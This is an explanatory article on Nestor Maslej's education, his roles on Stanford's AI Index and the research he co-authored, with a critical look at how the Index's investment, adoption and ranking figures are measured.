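# Nestor Maslej: his career and his work on Stanford's AI Index

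## How did Nestor Maslej come to work on the AI Index?

Nestor Maslej is a Canadian researcher who was editor-in-chief of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual statistical report on artificial intelligence, from the 2023 edition to the 2025 edition. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence publishes the Index, and the staff page of its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists him as editor-in-chief. Lorica introduced him as editor-in-chief of the 2025 report in *2025 Artificial Intelligence Index*, an episode of the podcast The Data Exchange. Sha Sajadieh holds the title in the 2026 edition.

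Maslej came to Stanford, probably in late 2021, after studying politics and economic development. Neither of the degrees in his biographies is in computer science. The AI Index already existed, and he worked on his first edition as a research associate under an earlier editor, Daniel Zhang.

### The AI Index

The Index's staff gather most of its figures from companies, research centres and public records, add some counts and surveys of their own, and chart the results to show trends from year to year. The figures include the number of AI papers each country publishes, the money investors put into AI companies, and scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to test and compare AI systems.

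The first edition of the AI Index came out in 2017. The project grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-running Stanford effort that commissions periodic assessments of the field. Its present home, HAI, opened at Stanford in 2019. *2022 Artificial Intelligence Index Report published* (Smith, 2022) lists earlier editions for 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021. No edition is dated 2020, so the 2022 report is the fifth.

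A steering committee of academics and people from industry leads the project, and a small staff writes the report. Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* lists Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as a founding member in 2017 and as co-chair from 2019 to 2024. In 2022 his co-director was Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. The committee's seven other members that year included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, the Index's founding director.

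Stanford HAI calls the Index an independent initiative in *Announcing the 2022 AI Index Report*, but that description needs some qualification because the 2022 committee included insiders. John Etchemendy sat on it while he was co-directing HAI with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, as Stanford HAI's *Annual Report* (2023) confirms for the year to August 2022. Other members had posts at Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and AI21 Labs, which all have a stake in the industry that the Index measures. These ties don't make the figures wrong, and people who build AI systems are useful advisers on how to measure them.

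The 2022 edition names policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public as its audience. According to the OECD's biography page *Nestor Maslej*, newspapers including *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* have cited the Index, and policymakers in countries including the United States, Germany and China have referred to Maslej's publications. The page gives no examples. Rise of AI's *Nestor Maslej* has nearly the same sentence about policymakers, with South Korea added, so the two pages probably come from the same text and should count as one source.

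Maslej explained the Index's purpose in January 2025, in the Policy Prompt episode *Measuring and Visualizing AI (grounding decisions in data with Nestor Maslej)*. Policy Prompt is a podcast from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank where he is a fellow, so the interview was friendly. He said that when the Index began, there were plenty of narratives about what AI could do but little quantitative data to check them against. He wanted people to be able to see how much the technology was improving and how much more attention businesses were giving it. One of the hosts suggested the word "baselines" for this, and Maslej adopted it.

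### Harvard, Oxford and Toronto

Maslej grew up in Toronto. The fullest account of his education is *Nestor Maslej*, an undated speaker biography on the website of Singularity, an American executive-education company. According to it, he graduated magna cum laude from Harvard College in 2017 with a bachelor of arts in Social Studies and was a member of Phi Beta Kappa, the oldest American honour society for undergraduates.

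Social Studies at Harvard is a demanding interdisciplinary programme. Students read classic social theory, including Marx and Weber, in a compulsory tutorial. Each student then picks a problem that involves more than one of economics, politics, history and sociology, learns methods suited to it, and writes a thesis in the final year. Maslej told Policy Prompt that economic development had interested him most as an undergraduate and that his thesis was on economic development in Eastern Europe. He did not give its title or say which countries it covered.

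His second degree is an MPhil in Comparative Government from the University of Oxford, which he received in 2021 with distinction, the highest result. In this two-year research degree in political science, students compare political institutions such as parties, electoral systems and executives across countries, and study why similar arrangements produce different results in different places. They also train in research methods, including statistics, and write a long thesis. The subject of Maslej's thesis is not in the biographies. In the interview he said only that, as a Canadian, he had wanted to understand development problems at home, and he mentioned residential schools, the boarding schools in which Canadian governments and churches kept Indigenous children apart from their families. It is unclear whether he wrote his thesis on these problems.

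Much of the AI Index consists of comparing countries on common measures and deciding whether each measure means the same thing in every country, which is ordinary work for a student of comparative politics. It is hard to know how much this counted in Maslej's favour at Stanford. He attributed his hiring to his background and to being in the right place at the right time.

The only account of why Maslej turned to AI is his own. He told Policy Prompt that he began to read more about transformative technologies during his master's degree, around the time he was growing dissatisfied with his relationship to social media, which he regarded as one of the main technologies of the day. AI seemed to him to be the next one. He gave this account more than two years after ChatGPT had made AI famous, and he may have remembered his reasons as neater than they were. Still, the dates support his main point,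 that he applied to work on AI before most policymakers were paying attention to it.

Before Stanford, Maslej also worked in Toronto as an analyst at several startups. The Singularity biography mentions this in one sentence, without giving the firms, the years or the kind of analysis. He most likely worked there between Harvard and Oxford. He finished his Harvard degree in 2017, and a two-year MPhil that ended in 2021 would have begun in 2019. In the interview, his account goes straight from the end of the master's to the Stanford application. However, the dates would also fit a short spell in Toronto in 2021.

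### Research associate on the 2022 edition

Maslej's biographies do not give a starting date, but staff lists place his arrival between the 2021 and 2022 editions of the AI Index. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021), published in March 2021, lists only two staff members, Daniel Zhang as research manager and editor in chief and Saurabh Mishra as program manager. A year later, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (Stanford HAI, 2022) lists Zhang with the same title and Maslej as research associate. Maslej recalls applying a year or so before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. This points to the second half of 2021, soon after Oxford.

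Maslej's first post on the Index was therefore research associate. The staff page gives him that title, and GARInstitute's *2022 AI Index Report by Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI*, a podcast episode about the new edition, introduced him the same way. Zhang was the only manager on the staff, and Maslej was the only associate. They worked with a handful of affiliated and graduate researchers, some of whom had jobs at the World Bank, Microsoft and the language-model company Cohere.

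HAI released the edition on 16 March 2022, according to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2022), and Zhang submitted it to a public repository of research papers on 2 May. *The AI Index 2022 Annual Report* (Zhang, Maslej and colleagues, 2022) lists thirteen authors there, including nine steering committee members and two affiliated researchers. Maslej is second, more likely because he was on the staff than because he was senior. The 2021 list followed the same pattern, with Zhang first, Mishra second and the committee's two co-directors at the end.

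The chapter credits are better evidence of what Maslej did. The edition has five chapters, on research and development, technical performance, technical AI ethics, the economy and education, and policy and governance. Only Zhang, Clark and Maslej are credited in all five. Maslej has no credit for the edition's survey of robotics researchers, or for the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, HAI's interactive comparison of countries' AI activity, which he would later manage. The credits show that he worked across the whole report from the start. They don't distinguish between data, analysis, advice and commentary, so no particular chart or finding can be attributed to him.

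The edition was broader than those before it. Zhang and colleagues expanded the chapter on technical performance, surveyed robotics researchers around the world, compiled records of AI legislation in 25 countries, and added a chapter on ways of measuring bias and other harms in AI systems. *The 2022 AI Index*, an article by Zhang and Clark on HAI's website, quotes Helen Ngo, an affiliated researcher who co-wrote the new chapter, describing it as "a starting point" for tracking how the leading systems perform on ethical measures.

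Its main finding was that larger language models were setting records on benchmarks but were also better at reproducing the biases in their training text. In tests, a 2021 model with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a system learns in training, showed a 29% increase in toxic output over a 2018 model with 117 million. The edition also reported that AI systems had already passed human scores on basic reading-comprehension tests. On a harder test, in which the system must pick the likelier explanation of an event, the human lead had shrunk from nine percentage points in 2019 to one in 2021.

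Much of the rest was counting, as with the legislative figures. The staff searched the legislative records of the 25 countries for bills containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" and counted those that had become law. The total rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021, when Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States passed three each. This method is easy to repeat and treats every country alike. But it counts a law that mentions AI in passing the same as one written to regulate it, and it misses laws that govern automated decisions without using the phrase. The total therefore reflects lawmakers' attention to AI more than the significance of the rules they made.

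The Index depended on outside suppliers for other subjects. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology contributed to the chapter on research, while LinkedIn and the data firms Emsi Burning Glass and NetBase Quid contributed to the chapter on the economy. The edition also included McKinsey's survey of companies, in which 29% of respondents recognised "equity and fairness" as a risk in adopting AI and 19% were taking steps to reduce it.

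Combining material from so many contributors can introduce errors, and the edition has at least one. Private investment in AI in 2021 is about $93.5 billion in the list of main findings but $96.5 billion in the co-directors' letter a page earlier. The letter also gives growth of 103% from $46 billion, which fits only the lower figure, so the mistake is probably in the letter. HAI also had to correct wrong data on the cost of robotic arms in Zhang and Clark's article. Neither error changes a conclusion, but they give some idea of the checking that a staff of two had to do.

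Part of Maslej's job was to brief people outside the university, and at first there was little demand. He told Policy Prompt that before ChatGPT came out, policymakers he wrote to would answer that they were happy to talk but had other things to worry about. After it came out, some of them wrote back to ask whether he still had time for the briefing.

Maslej took over the Index from Zhang as research manager and editor-in-chief between March 2022 and the publication of the next edition in April 2023. Zhang stayed at the institute. Stanford HAI's *Staff*, an undated list, gives his position as senior manager for policy initiatives and Maslej's as research manager.

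## What did he do as editor-in-chief, and what is his role now?

In the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI gave Zhang's full title, "Research Manager and Editor in Chief", to Maslej. The staff page of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) uses the same wording. Gradient Flow's *An In-Depth Look at the Stanford AI Index Report*, an edited version of Maslej's conversation with Lorica, includes both halves of the title for the 2025 edition.

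The recommended citations for 2023 and 2024 list Maslej first among fourteen authors. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (Maslej, Fattorini and colleagues, 2024) kept the 2024 citation's author order when it was posted to a public repository of research papers on 29 May. As with Zhang, Maslej seems to be listed first because of his job.

### The editor's job

Maslej's successor as editor-in-chief, Sha Sajadieh, manages the report's direction and development alongside the steering committee, according to a Stanford HAI staff biography. Maslej probably did much the same, but he was also research manager, which is now a separate job.

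The first task was choosing what to measure. Some older benchmarks were becoming saturated, meaning that most systems scored near the top and the results were no longer informative. The 2023 edition reported this for ImageNet, which tests image recognition, and SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. The 2024 edition therefore covered harder tests that had appeared in 2023, including SWE-bench for coding and MMMU for general reasoning. It also gave more space to human judgement, particularly Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes between their answers.

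The 2023 Index credited eleven organisations with supplying data, and the 2024 Index credited eighteen. LinkedIn and the labour-market firm Lightcast supplied figures on jobs and skills, GitHub on software projects, and the International Federation of Robotics on robots. Many of these suppliers own the records behind their figures, which limits how much an editor can check. The team's own research is easier to verify. For the 2024 edition, for example, the team compared the safety and fairness tests that leading AI developers run, and found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly used different ones.

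The staff then charted the figures and put the raw data and charts online with each edition so that readers could check them. Maslej had one research associate, Loredana Fattorini, who held his old post. The rest of the 2024 team were eight affiliated and graduate researchers and eleven undergraduates. Small errors still got through. The 2024 report, citing the pollster Pew, puts the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in 2022 at 37%, but Maslej gave 38% in *Inside The New AI Index* (2024), his article about the edition for Stanford HAI.

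People wrote the original text of the 2024 edition, then used ChatGPT and Claude to tighten and copy-edit it. The report discloses this on its citation page. Both tools come from companies that the Index measures, though copy-editing is unlikely to affect its findings.

The steering committee was above the editor. In the 2024 report, only four people have credits in all nine chapters: Maslej, Fattorini, co-director Raymond Perrault, and Vanessa Parli, a committee member who was HAI's director of research programs. Most other members have credits in a few chapters, often near their own fields. Brynjolfsson, for example, is credited in the chapters on the economy and technical performance. The other members probably advised on subjects they knew, while the group of four coordinated the whole report.

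Once an edition was out, Maslej had to explain it to businesses as well as policymakers. Quid, one of the Index's data suppliers, advertised a conversation with him on an event page dated 28 May 2025, *A Deep Dive Into the 2025 Stanford AI Index Report* (2025). The conversation was to cover what the data meant for healthcare, retail and other business, and the programme included half an hour for an introduction to Quid and a live demonstration. A supplier was using the Index's editor to attract people to a sales event, which is common in business but fits a little awkwardly with the Index's claim to be independent.

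### The 2023 edition

The first edition under Maslej came out in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In *2023 AI Index* (2023), an article for Stanford HAI, he wrote that this edition had more of the team's own data and analysis than any before it. The team added a chapter on public opinion and a study of AI's environmental effects. It also analysed foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. It is not public which of these additions were his idea.

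The report's first headline finding was that companies had overtaken universities in releasing significant machine learning models. Universities released most of these models until 2014, but in 2022 companies released 32 and universities three. According to the report, this happened because the best systems now needed more data, computing power and money than universities usually have.

Private investment in AI fell 26.7% in 2022 to $91.9 billion, its first decline in a decade. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, 78% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans.

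The team also extended its count of AI laws from 25 countries to 127, and found that they had passed 37 in 2022. The previous edition counted 18 laws, but much of the difference may come from the added countries, so only figures within a single edition are fairly comparable. Maslej noted that the laws' aims ranged from limiting the risks of automation to using AI for weather forecasting.

### The 2024 edition

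The main text of the next edition grew from 343 pages to 457. A new chapter covered AI in science and medicine, with examples such as GNoME, a system that helps researchers discover materials. The chapter on technical AI ethics became one on "responsible AI", which included the comparison of developers' tests.

One main finding was that American institutions had produced 61 notable AI models in 2023, compared with 21 from the European Union and 15 from China. Another was that investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, had grown almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, even though total private investment in AI fell for a second year. In the Ipsos survey, 52% of people said that AI products and services made them nervous, up 13 percentage points from 2022.

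The edition also reported that, as of 2023, AI had passed human scores on some tests of image classification and English but was still behind on harder tasks such as competition mathematics. By the 2026 edition, several models had matched or passed the human level in competition mathematics.

### The 2025 edition

The report then stopped growing. The 2025 edition had 456 pages and eight chapters, one fewer than in 2024, according to insideHPC's podcast page *The Annual Stanford AI Index Reveals a Fast-Changing Industry* (2025).

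One finding Maslej presented in 2025 was that the price of running an AI model had dropped very quickly. The two earlier editions had drawn attention to how much companies spent on training one. In November 2022, it cost about $20 to process a million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models work with, at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. By October 2024, a model with the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost seven cents, a fall by a factor of more than 280. According to Gradient Flow, Maslej said this took about a year and a half, but the two dates are 23 months apart.

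American institutions produced 40 notable models in 2024, compared with 15 from China and three from Europe, but the best Chinese models had almost caught up in quality. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 78% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business. According to the 2023 edition, that share had been between 50% and 60% for several years.

The count of notable American models fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, but this doesn't establish that American output fell by as much. The count depends on someone's judgment about which models are notable, and it can fall because fewer models met the standard, because companies released fewer but larger ones, or because the compilers had not yet found them all.

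### Weak points in the data

All three of Maslej's editions compared countries partly by private investment, a measure the Index has since criticized. In the 2023 edition, the United States had $47.4 billion, about 3.5 times China's $13.4 billion. In his 2024 article, Maslej put the American total at $67.2 billion, nearly nine times the Chinese one. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at more than 23 times, but warns that private investment probably understates China's total spending, because the Chinese government also invests through its "guidance funds".

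This is a serious objection. The Chinese state funds much that private investors fund in the United States, so counting only private money exaggerates the American lead. Maslej's figure was correct, and he did call it private investment. But his 2024 article gave the ratio without the warning, under the heading "Worldwide, America Dominates". A policymaker who read only the article could easily have mistaken the ratio for the difference in total spending.

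Revisions are another problem. The 2022 edition put private investment in 2021 at about $93.5 billion. The 2023 edition reported a 26.7% fall to $91.9 billion, which implies a 2021 total of about $125 billion, roughly a third higher than the original figure. The supplier may have found more deals or changed its definitions. Measured against the original figure, investment fell by less than 2%. Investment fell either way, but the size of the fall depends on a revision that the list of main findings doesn't mention.

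The choice of measure can matter just as much. The 2024 edition compared closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers, with open ones, which anyone can download. On ten benchmarks, the closed models had a median advantage of 24.2%. A year later Maslej used Chatbot Arena instead, where the gap had shrunk from about 8 percentage points in January 2024 to 2% by February 2025. Most of the difference between 24.2% and 2% comes from the change of measure, so comparing them would exaggerate how much the gap narrowed. The fall from 8 to 2 is the meaningful comparison because both figures come from Chatbot Arena.

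Some of the organisations that supply the figures have a vested interest in them. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and its survey counts a company that uses AI in one department the same as one that uses it everywhere. The 2026 edition's introduction acknowledges that much of the data about AI comes from organisations with a stake in its success.

There is little sign that the committee's industry members softened the results. The 2024 edition criticised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by name for testing their models in ways that outsiders could not easily compare. At the time, Clark of Anthropic was co-director and James Manyika of Google was on the committee. The greater risk is probably what companies don't disclose, since the Index can only chart data that somebody is willing to provide.

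### The handover to Sha Sajadieh

Maslej was still editor-in-chief when Lorica released their podcast conversation on 17 April 2025. Quid's page for its May event lists him as a research manager at HAI, and insideHPC published its discussion with him about the 2025 edition in August. The 2026 edition, published in April 2026, lists Sajadieh as "Lead and Editor-in-Chief" and Fattorini as research manager. The change therefore came between the spring of 2025 and April 2026, probably not before August 2025.

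On 20 January, Stanford HAI (2026) announced changes to the steering committee. It welcomed six new members and thanked two who were leaving, Etchemendy and the computer scientist Katrina Ligett, but didn't mention the editor. Clark had already stopped being co-chair in 2024. Maslej's departure from the editorship was one of several changes at the Index in this period, but there is no evidence that they were connected. Neither the reason for his departure nor its exact date is public.

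Before joining HAI, Sajadieh spent nearly ten years leading product development at companies including Google and Netflix. Her degree, from the University of California, Berkeley, is in interdisciplinary studies. She also took over the public side of the job. On 15 April 2026 she presented the new edition in Washington, at the event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026). Elham Tabassi, who had joined the steering committee in January, hosted the event. On 20 May Sajadieh led the Stanford seminar *Inside the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

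The Index changed somewhat under her. Sajadieh, Fattorini and colleagues (2026) split the chapter that Maslej's team had introduced in 2024 into separate chapters on science and medicine. *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* also has a framework for analysing AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own AI, and new estimates of what generative AI is worth to its users. The main text is shorter, at 384 pages. The report lists seven organisations that provided data, compared with eighteen in 2024, and a team of seven people.

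Some of its findings continue trends from Maslej's editions. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. The share of organisations using AI had risen to 88%, but the share using AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, was still in single digits in almost every business function. The low use of agents helps put the 88% in context, since an organisation can count as an adopter while using AI very little.

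### His present role

Maslej still works on the Index as one of three affiliated researchers on the 2026 edition, which gives his affiliation as Stanford University. The recommended citation lists him eighth of 23 authors. He is credited in five of the nine chapters, though the credits don't show how much work he did: research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, and policy and governance.

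In late November 2026, Stanford HAI still listed Maslej among the Index's affiliated researchers, with the title "Research Assistant". American universities often give this title to graduate students, but also to others who help with research. HAI lists Stanford's student researchers under a separate heading, which doesn't include him. This is only weak evidence that he is not studying, because another affiliated researcher is a doctoral student at an Italian university. No new job or course of study is public.

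HAI's page for *Presenting the 2025 AI Index*, a talk he gave about his last edition as editor, now describes him as a research assistant. He was research manager when that edition came out, so the website has probably attached his current title to an old event.

The Rise of AI speaker biography, *Nestor Maslej*, still listed him as research manager and AI Index editor-in-chief in August 2026, months after Sajadieh's first edition. In January 2026, the OECD's page, *Nestor Maslej*, described him as the research manager in charge of the Index, which may already have been out of date. He is now best described as a former editor-in-chief of the AI Index and an affiliated researcher on its 2026 edition.

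## What research has he co-authored besides the annual report?

Most of Maslej's other research is also about measuring AI, though each project covers a narrower question than the Index. The publication list *Nestor Maslej* has 14 entries from 2022 to 2025, including two duplicates and four editions of the AI Index, which leaves eight other works. He contributed to these and to three later publications from November 2025 to February 2026, but other people led the projects, and he is not the first author of any of them.

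### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

The Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries by the level of AI activity, development and impact in each. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) announced a new version of the tool that November. In it, Maslej gave much the same reason for the tool as for the Index, that popular stories about AI needed to be checked against figures. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method. Maslej is the second of its seven authors.

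The tool combines 42 indicators for 36 countries, in eight groups called pillars. The research and development pillar has 13 indicators, including patents and journal citations, while the diversity pillar has only one. Since dollars, patents and laws can't simply be added together, the tool first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100, where the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100:

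Indicator score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Each indicator has a weight from 0 to 10. A country's score for a pillar is the weighted average of its scores on that pillar's indicators. The pillars have their own weights, and the final index is the weighted average of the pillar scores.

An invented example shows how much a country's overall score depends on the weights. Suppose there are only two pillars, research and policy, and research has one indicator, the number of papers. The lowest country publishes 1,000 papers and the highest 21,000. Country A publishes 17,000, so it scores 100 × 16,000 / 20,000 = 80. Country B publishes 9,000 and scores 40. On policy, A scores 30 and B scores 90.

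| Invented example | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Research score | 80 | 40 |
| Policy score | 30 | 90 |
| Index if research has weight 10 and policy 4 | 65.7 | 54.3 |
| Index if both have weight 10 | 55 | 65 |

B overtakes A once the policy weight passes about 6.7, although nothing about either country has changed.

Users can set the weights with sliders, but the published ranking uses defaults, which are the medians of the weights proposed by four senior members of the AI Index team. Research and development has a weight of 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, and policy and governance 4. Responsible AI, education and public opinion have 2 each, and diversity has 1. The four team members considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. They gave three indicators a weight of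 zero for the same reason, so the default ranking uses only 39 indicators.

With these weights, the United States scored 70.06 for 2023, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21. The order below the top two is fragile, since only about nine points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth. Adjusting for population puts Luxembourg first, Singapore second and the United States third.

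The default weights give some odd results. Whether a country has a national AI strategy is a yes-or-no indicator, and it makes up 38.46% of a pillar that makes up 11.43% of the index. Having a strategy is therefore worth about 4.4 points, as long as at least one other country has none. Private investment is worth at most 3.6 points and notable AI models at most 3.7. It is hard to believe that publishing a strategy matters more than either. The 4.4 points are also nearly as large as the gap between the United Arab Emirates in fifth place and Singapore in tenth.

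The 0-to-100 scale also has a drawback, because one dominant country pushes down the other countries' scores. American private investment in 2023 was nearly nine times China's, so China scores only about 12 out of 100 on that indicator despite ranking second. But the indicator has a small weight, so this accounts for only about three points of China's 30-point gap with the United States.

Where a country has no figure, the tool uses the median of all the countries, which makes the score too high for a country that would have been below the median and too low for one that would have been above it. Fattorini and colleagues normally required 70% data coverage, but they included six countries that fell short, among them Russia and Saudi Arabia, because of their strategic importance. They advise caution with those results.

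When Stanford HAI announced the 2023 ranking, it described the United States as "quickly pulling away" from China. That was a fair description of the ranking, which mostly counts amounts, such as papers, patents and dollars. But the ranking has no indicator for how good a country's best models are, and within months the AI Index reported that the best Chinese models had almost caught up.

The same seven authors updated the tool a year later in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), which extended the data through 2024 and cut the number of indicators. According to the news site AI Spectrum India, the new version scores 23 indicators in seven pillars, and India rose from seventh place to third with a score of 21.59. But the 2024 version had India fourth, with 25.54. The team probably recalculated the earlier years with the new indicators, in which case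 ranks from the two versions aren't comparable. In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI promised another update by the end of the year.

### The cost of training frontier models

Maslej co-authored *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study of what AI models cost to train, which developers rarely publish. For the 2024 edition of the AI Index, the staff had worked with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, to estimate these costs from the price of renting chips. The paper studies them in more detail and was supported by a grant from the AI Index. Maslej is fourth of its six authors, four of whom were at Epoch.

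Maslej and his co-authors studied 41 AI models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was, when released, among the ten models trained with the most computing power up to that time.

Hardware was the main difficulty. A company that trains a model on its own chips still has the chips afterwards, so charging their full price to one model would exaggerate its cost. The team instead charged each model for the value its chips lost during training. They assumed that this value falls at the rate at which newer chips offer more performance for the money, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip with about 72% of its value after one year. Their formula is:

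Hardware cost ≈ value per chip when training starts × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the value per chip includes a share of the servers and networking. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 chips worth $20,000 each, or $200 million in total, would use 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days and lose about $16 million in value. The gap between the purchase price and the value used can be wider in practice. The team estimates that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run used up only about $40 million in hardware value and electricity.

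They calculated the energy cost by multiplying the chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the share of that power it draws in practice, the data centre's overhead for cooling and power distribution, and the price of electricity. They assumed that graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for training, draw 75% of their rated power on average and Google's own chips draw 43%.

They estimated staff costs for only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They counted the people credited on each model's paper, estimated how much of their time each had spent on it, and multiplied by typical pay and the length of the project. For most models, they assumed that a contributor spent between 5% and 80% of full-time hours on the work, with a median of 20%. Median pay, including company shares, was $330,000 a year. For these four models they also included the computing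 power used in experiments and failed attempts, which they estimated brought the total to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run alone.

On this fuller count, staff made up 29% to 49% of a model's development cost, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. The staff share is the least certain, because Gemini's paper lists 941 people and a small change in the assumption about how much each worked would change the total considerably.

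The main result was that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate the cost doubles about every nine months. Costs estimated from rental prices grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5 times a year, but were about twice as high on average.

The growth rate is much more reliable than the cost of any one model. For models trained on GPUs, the team thought the true cost could be 0.3 to 4 times their estimate. They put Gemini Ultra's cost at $30 million, whereas the 2024 AI Index had used rental prices and put it at $191 million. They could check their figures against costs known from other sources for only two models. For OPT-175B, the cost based on Meta's training log was about $2 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million, and the ownership method gave $0.7 million, which is about two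 thirds too low.

Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and assumed that costs would grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. Using the low and high ends of their interval for the growth rate gives about $560 million and $2.3 billion, before allowing for uncertainty in GPT-4's cost. They thought costs might reach $1 billion sooner, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said in April 2024 that a single run that year would probably cost close to that much.

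These are 2024 estimates, and the newer public evidence is mixed. The 2025 AI Index estimated that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, cost about $170 million at rental prices. That is slightly less than its figure for Gemini Ultra the year before, so the published estimates had stopped following the trend. However, they cover only models whose developers reveal enough for an estimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. This weakens the study's suggestion that only the best-funded organisations would be able to build advanced models, though it doesn't refute a trend in the largest runs.

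The billion-dollar projection is also hard for outsiders to check. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that computing power was one of the subjects developers disclosed least about. AI21 Labs published its usage in 2024 and then stopped.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Maslej has worked on the Foundation Model Transparency Index since it began in 2023. It scores the companies that build foundation models on how much they make public about them. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators covering what goes into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. One indicator, for example, is whether a company discloses the size of its model. The team searched for public information on ten companies and scored each one's flagship model. The companies could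 contest their scores before publication, and eight did. The average score was 37 out of 100, and the highest was Meta's 54. Maslej is fifth of the paper's eight authors.

Each indicator is worth one point, whereas the Vibrancy Tool uses weights that people can dispute. But this means a trivial indicator can count as much as an important one. Companies also earn points for disclosure rather than good conduct, so a company could score well by fully describing bad practices.

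For the second edition, the team asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and fourteen did, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which Maslej also co-authored. The average score rose to 58. Much of the rise came from companies disclosing information in these reports that they had never published before, which was partly the purpose of the new procedure.

In the 2025 edition, where Maslej is fourth of eight authors, the average score fell from 58 to about 41 across 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Wan and colleagues interpret the fall as a reversal of the previous year's progress. They may be right, since Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37. However, they had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and they had to collect the information on six companies themselves. The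 two averages alone therefore can't show how much of the fall came from changes in what companies disclosed and how much from changes in what the index measured.

### Gender bias and worker surveillance

Text embedding models, used in search engines and other products, turn words into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) examines whether these models link occupations with one gender more than the other. Maslej is second of four authors. The team measured whether each of nine models placed words such as "nurse" and "captain" closer to "woman" or to "man", and closer to "girl" or to "boy".

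All nine models made gendered associations, but the associations differed. Most linked caring jobs with women and leadership with men. But Meta's Llama 2 placed every occupation on the list closer to the female words, including "construction worker". Rakivnenko and colleagues sensibly advise businesses to check the specific model and words they plan to use.

Their comparisons between models are less convincing. Embedding models can spread words out over different ranges, so a gap of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in two models. Llama's result may also have little to do with jobs, because its number list for "woman" could be closer to most words than its list for "man". The team also tested the Chinese-language version of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's model on English words, which might explain why "sheriff" was among the occupations it linked most strongly with women.

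Maslej's other paper on AI's effects on people is a policy argument with no original measurements. In *A policy primer and roadmap on AI worker surveillance and productivity scoring tools*, Merve Hickok and Maslej (2023) considered software that employers use to monitor workers and rate their output in offices, warehouses and gig work. They examined the assumptions behind these tools and compared their use with existing statements of principle, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They concluded that workers without legal protection or strong unions are poorly placed to challenge the tools, and recommended changes that American federal agencies and unions could make.

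### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a much larger project, and Maslej is one of its many contributors. It grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It is meant to give governments a common account of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how people can manage them. It leaves the choice of policies to governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the first full edition came out in January 2025.

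A team of writers drafts the text from published research. An advisory panel then comments on the draft. About 30 governments nominate members of the panel, as do bodies including the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. Senior academic advisers and outside reviewers, some of them from AI companies and civil society groups, also read drafts. The chair and the writers decide what to do with the comments, so a government can object to a passage but cannot remove it. This makes the report more independent than a text that diplomats negotiate line by line, and a government can support the project without committing to every finding.

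AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report, so the team began publishing shorter updates between editions. Maslej was in the writing group for the first, the First Key Update of October 2025. The group found that recent gains in ability had come largely from training models to reason step by step and letting them use more computing power when answering, and less from building larger models. It also reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons.

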